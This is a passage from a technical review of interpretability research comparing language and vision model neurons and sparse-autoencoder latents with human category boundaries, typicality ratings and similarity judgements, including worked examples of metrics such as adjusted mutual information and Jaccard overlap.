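The model also needed few neurons at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers, which process only the tokens sent to them, raised the loss by 2.9%. But this model may be unusually sparse. For the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%.

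Anthropic's evidence covers neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears to have two unrelated jobs if one looks only at its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This is a kind of recurrence within one model, but it is less surprising because all layers read from and add to the same residual stream.

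The "John" neuron seems to be a real unit of computation, but it is closer to a rule for producing a word than to a human concept of a person or a tool. If human concepts appear in combinations of such neurons, the axis claim could fail for single neurons while the readout claim and even the similarity claim hold. Shone and Dunlap's own results on factual knowledge support this possibility, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

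A second study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods. Neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The steering result supports the claim that models use what neurons represent, but it doesn't favour neurons over other directions, because the trained methods worked about equally well.

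Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are the right units of analysis. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, clean neurons would be of limited help to studies that take "dangerous" or "joyful" directions from the residual stream, where features would still overlap.

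Neurons also change with model size. Cammarata trained versions of the new image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. One-to-one matching would give a smaller and a larger version a low score even if they organised cars in the same way. The same could happen when researchers compare a network with a person who knows only a few kinds of car.

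## Discovered features against human categories and typicality

A direction that recurs in every run and every model may still separate things that people group together. In the 1970s, psychologists recorded how people sort things into categories and which members of each category they find typical. Researchers can use these data to check whether a model groups birds together and whether it represents robins as more typical birds than penguins.

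### Category boundaries

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three of these records for *From Tokens to Thoughts*. Two come from Eleanor Rosch, whose work led to prototype theory. One of these covers 48 items in eight categories, and the other covers 552 items in ten. The third record is from the 1978 study in which people disagreed about whether bookends are furniture, and it covers 449 items in 18 categories.

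For more than 40 models, they took a vector for each item and ran k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They asked for as many clusters as there were human categories and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H₁, H₂) − E[I])

Here I is how many bits of information an item's cluster gives about its human category, E[I] is the average for random clusters of the same sizes, and H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings. Identical groupings score 1, and random clusters score 0 on average. Suppose a model puts a robin at 0, a penguin at 3, a trout at 4 and a salmon at 5 on a single axis. With two clusters, k-means leaves the robin on its own. The clusters give 0.31 bits about which animals are birds. Separating any one animal from the other three would give the same amount, so E[I] is also 0.31 and the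 AMI is 0.

The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Most of the agreement appeared in the first fifth of OLMo-7B's training steps. These results are good evidence that the models separate many of the categories people do, though far from perfectly.

It is less clear how much of this is already present in the static vectors, before the first layer. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for these vectors, but none of the detailed scores in their appendix is above 0.29. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test on eight models and got 0.06 to 0.12.

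### Typicality

Shani and colleagues then computed the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the cosines with people's typicality ratings. The table gives rank correlations for static vectors.

| Model | Rosch, 48 items | Rosch, 552 items | 1978 study, 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
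| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Word2vec, by far the simplest of these models, did about as well as any. Newer models often split a word into pieces, and the average of the pieces may not mean much. This can explain at most part of the result, because Gemma splits these items into no more pieces than BERT does. Processing the words in context didn't help. At the layer with the best clusters, BERT's correlation on the smallest set fell from 0.38 to −0.12.

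The test may underestimate how well the models match human typicality, because the paper's main text says it compares each item with the category's name. Prototype theory predicts that robins resemble other birds, not the word "bird". People use "bird" in different sentences from "robin", so its vector may be far from the centre of the vectors for birds. A closer test of the theory would use the difference of means between the other birds and the non-birds. The captions of the paper's results describe a comparison with the centre of a cluster, which would be closer to this.

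### The compression account

Shani and colleagues explain the weak typicality by arguing that models compress concepts aggressively, while people keep richer and less efficient ones. They score a grouping of n items into clusters of size n_c by

L = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c + βD

where D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β is 1. The first two terms measure how much information the grouping keeps about which item is which. A low L means few bits and tight clusters. The models' clusters always had a lower L than the human categories.

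The method nearly guarantees this result. Human categories have no coordinates, so D has to use the model's vectors, and k-means chooses its clusters to make D small. In the example with four animals, the human categories (birds and fish) need 1 bit and have a D of 1.25, so L is 2.25. The k-means clusters need 0.81 bits and have a D of 0.5, so L is 1.31. No other division into two groups has a D as low as 0.5. The lower score therefore shows little more than that the model's clusters differ from people's. Using a space fitted to human similarity judgements would be equally valid, and would favour the human categories.

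### Overlap between active latents

A whole activation vector mixes everything a model represents about a word. Bolik and colleagues therefore tested whether SAE latents, which are supposed to separate the ingredients, come closer to human categories. They put each word into the sentence "This is a robin", noted which latents were active on the word, and ignored how strongly. The similarity of two words with the sets of latents A and B is then their Jaccard overlap:

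J(A, B) = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

This formula uses the same components as Tversky's contrast model, so the study comes close to testing whether latents behave like Tversky's features. However, J is symmetric and weights every latent equally.

The table gives the AMI with human categories at the best layer.

| Model | Cosine between raw activations | Overlap between latents | SAEs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
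| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1 |

In the three largest Gemma models, the best of six SAEs did slightly better than the raw activations, though this selection favors the SAEs. The raw activations did better in every other case. SAE latents therefore recover human category boundaries to some extent, but no better than the activations they come from.

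In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues found a similar broad grouping among latent directions in Gemma 2 2B. Latents for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in the first layer and mostly separate in the last. This evidence is weaker because they judged the grouping by eye and found the latents by searching automatically written labels. Such searches could return the wrong concept, as when "fox" returned latents about Fox News.

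To test typicality, Bolik and colleagues ranked each category's members by their overlap with the category's name. In most categories, the correlation with the human ranking was close to zero. The main text covers only the 270-million-parameter model, but the appendix reports similarly weak correlations in the other seven models.

These results are compatible with the small positive correlations that Shani and colleagues found in large models. In a category of 25 items, about the average size in the 1978 study, rank correlations vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true correlation were 0.15, nearly a quarter of such categories would still show a negative correlation.

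Treating latents as on or off could also hide differences in typicality. Suppose one latent responds to birds and another to swimming animals, with strengths of (9, 3) for "bird", (8, 3) for "robin" and (3, 8) for "penguin". Both latents are active for all three words, so "robin" and "penguin" each have an overlap of 1 with "bird". Their cosine similarities to "bird", which take strength into account, are 0.999 and 0.63. But the on-or-off coding can't be the main problem, because the cosine between raw activations also takes strength into account, and it hardly matched human typicality either. The overlap rankings were much closer to the raw cosine rankings than to people's. An SAE seems to preserve much of the model's own similarity structure, including the parts that aren't human-like.

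### Shovels and yellow shovels

If latents worked like a list of features, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add latents and leave the old ones in place, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Suppose "shovel" activates latents for tools, digging, gardens, metal and handles, and "yellow" adds one for yellow and one for bright things. "Shovel" and "yellow shovel" should then share five of seven latents, an overlap of 0.71. If the latents for metal and gardens switch off, the noun loses 40% of its latents, and the two phrases share only three of the seven, an overlap of 0.43.

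Bolik and colleagues measured this loss on the noun itself in 200 phrases, adding as many as five adjectives, such as colours and sizes. The noun typically lost 20–60% of its latents. The first adjective usually removed the most latents, and losses tended to be larger in deeper layers.

SAEs can pass this test. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known directions together, and the latents for a combination mostly matched the expected set, with overlaps of about 0.8 to 1. TopK SAEs are an exception because they keep a fixed number of latents active, so each new latent must replace an old one. But SAEs without this limit also lost many latents in real models.

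Some of the lost latents may have already served their function. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these had faded to near zero, and few had the strongly negative values that would suggest the model was suppressing them.

Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is interference. Latent directions overlap, so adding "yellow" could push another latent below its threshold. Adding random latent directions to the activations caused similar losses in some layers, but not the same pattern across layers and models. The second is absorption, in which a specific latent such as "yellow tool" replaces a general one such as "tool". SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern, so absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

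The study shows clearly that these latents don't combine like items on a list, but it doesn't show that human concepts combine differently from the latents. It didn't ask people which features of a shovel they still think of when the shovel is yellow. Many yellow shovels are plastic toys for the beach, so a person might also stop thinking of metal and gardens. Asking people to list features for "shovel" and "yellow shovel" would give a human rate of loss to compare with the model's. Testing the model with a nearly empty adjective, as in "a particular shovel", would show how much of its loss comes from putting any word before the noun.

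### How many latents a concept takes

If a concept is spread over many latents, no single latent can match it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, measured the spread in a GPT-2 that they had trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. The concepts were six relations, such as a person's birth city or employer. For each relation, they calculated the share b_k of the average latent activity that came from latent k, and then the effective number of latents:

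exp(−Σ b_k ln b_k)

The result is 1 when only one latent is active and 4 when four latents are equally active. If one of the four has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, the result is 2.6.

By this measure, each relation was spread over hundreds to thousands of latents in an ordinary SAE. That probably overstates how finely the SAE splits the concept, because the measure counts every latent that a question activates. A question about someone's birth city, for example, also activates latents for names, grammar and question words.

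Yang and colleagues then reserved one latent for each relation and continued training with labels. The training rewarded each reserved latent for being the most active on questions about its relation, penalised correlations between reserved and other latents, and required the reserved latents to predict the answer. The effective number fell to about 1, but the comparison is uneven because the paper defines the measure for the new SAE over only the reserved latents, which caps it at six.

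Other tests give stronger evidence that the supervision worked. At layer 6, the right latent was the most active for 91% of questions with new wording, compared with 17% by chance. Steering with another relation's latent made the model give the correct answer for that relation 85% of the time. For instance, the model answered a question about a person's birth date with the name of their university.

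Supervised training made these directions match human concepts, so the researchers supplied the match rather than discovering it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping may not reflect how the model itself represents the relations. Steering does show that the directions can control the answers. One could test how much the method can impose by labeling the questions arbitrarily, for example by treating birth cities and employers as a single relation, and checking whether the new latents work just as well.

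### Neurons selected by concept

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, report much closer agreement with people. They also used labels, but to select existing neurons in the Pythia language models. For each concept, such as "cat", they had another model write 400 sentences about it. They then scored each neuron by its average precision, which measures how well its activity alone distinguishes the cat sentences from 1,000 sentences about other concepts. A neuron unrelated to cats would score about 0.29. They kept neurons that scored above 0.5 as "expert" neurons.

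The similarity of two concepts is measured here as the Jaccard overlap between their sets of expert neurons. On 1,000 pairs from MEN, a set of human relatedness ratings, the rank correlation between this overlap and the ratings was 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 in models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Agreement between people was 0.84. When similarity was instead measured as the cosine between single-word vectors from the last layer, the correlation with the ratings never rose above 0.25.

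Bolik and colleagues also used Jaccard overlap, so the formula can't explain why their results look so much worse. The on-or-off coding probably doesn't explain it either, because the agreement with people hardly changed when Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced the sets with each neuron's exact score.

The human data are probably a large part of the reason. MEN's word pairs range from closely related to unrelated, so a model can do well by placing "cat" closer to "dog" than to "bridge". To match typicality ratings, it has to rank members of the same category, such as different birds. The categories in Bolik and colleagues' boundary test are a fairer comparison, and the latents had moderate success on them.

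The two studies also differed in their input: one used a single short sentence, which gives little information about a robin, while the other used 400 sentences describing it in many situations. The instructions for writing those 400 sentences included a dictionary definition to specify which sense of the word to use. But the wording of the sentences could create some of the similarity between concepts. Sentences about cats and dogs share words like "pet" and "fur", so a neuron that only detects "fur" could count as an expert on both animals. Hollowell's work on emotion vectors showed how much structure can come from the vocabulary of such texts. A word-count baseline built from the same sentences would show how much the neurons add beyond word counts.

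It is also unclear whether the match with human judgments depends on using individual neurons. The weak baseline used one word without context, while the neuron method used hundreds of sentences. Averaging whole activation vectors over the same sentences would be a fairer comparison. If the averages matched human judgments as well as the neurons do, or if randomly rotated axes gave equally good "experts", the result would support the similarity claim but not the axis claim.

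Fedzechkina and colleagues also looked for hierarchy. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts on all of "cat", "dog", "cheetah" and "horse" were also experts on "animal". The average was 8% when they paired "animal" with members of another category, such as clothing. Across ten categories, the share of members' common expert neurons that were also experts on the category name ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. Yet category names overlapped less with their members than the members did with each other. For example, "motorcycle" was closer to "bicycle" than to "vehicle". This supports the suspicion that comparing items with the category's name is a poor way to measure typicality.

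### Whether people can predict a feature

Another approach starts from a model's features rather than human categories and tests whether people understand them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with SAE latents from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a latent, heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new photograph. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses, including written descriptions from a second task.

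Earlier studies asked people which of two new images would activate a unit. Colin and colleagues found that people could partly solve this task by elimination. Even when the example images were almost uninformative, people chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. Clicking avoids this problem because there is no wrong image to rule out.

They scored each click by the share p of the heatmap with values below the clicked point. If m is the share below the heatmap's average value, a click above the average scores

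0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

and a click below it scores 0.5 × p/m. For a latent that responds only in a small spot, m might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.95 would score 0.875. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but a random click scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is only 0.35 for this latent. The scores therefore put latents with small spots at a disadvantage, yet models whose latents respond in small areas still did better. That makes the link between locality and interpretability more credible.

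The best model, which learned from labelled images, scored 86 out of 100. Four newer foundation models of similar size, which learned from unlabelled images or from captions, scored between 71 and 80. The study used latents chosen for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, which may have favoured models trained on labels. In the second task, people described the latents in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, although its latents were the hardest to locate and people agreed least about what they were. People's confidence in a description is therefore poor evidence that the latent matches the concept described.

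In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) found that models that reflected broad human categories had more interpretable latents, while agreement with finer human similarity judgements didn't predict interpretability. The second result is weaker than it sounds. They report that fine-grained agreement was high in all the models, so it varied too little to predict much, and with only six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. People can also learn to predict a latent that matches none of their own categories. For example, someone who sees nine photographs of bananas, road signs and taxis may work out that a latent responds to yellow edges and click in the right place every time, even if they had never thought of yellow edges as a category.
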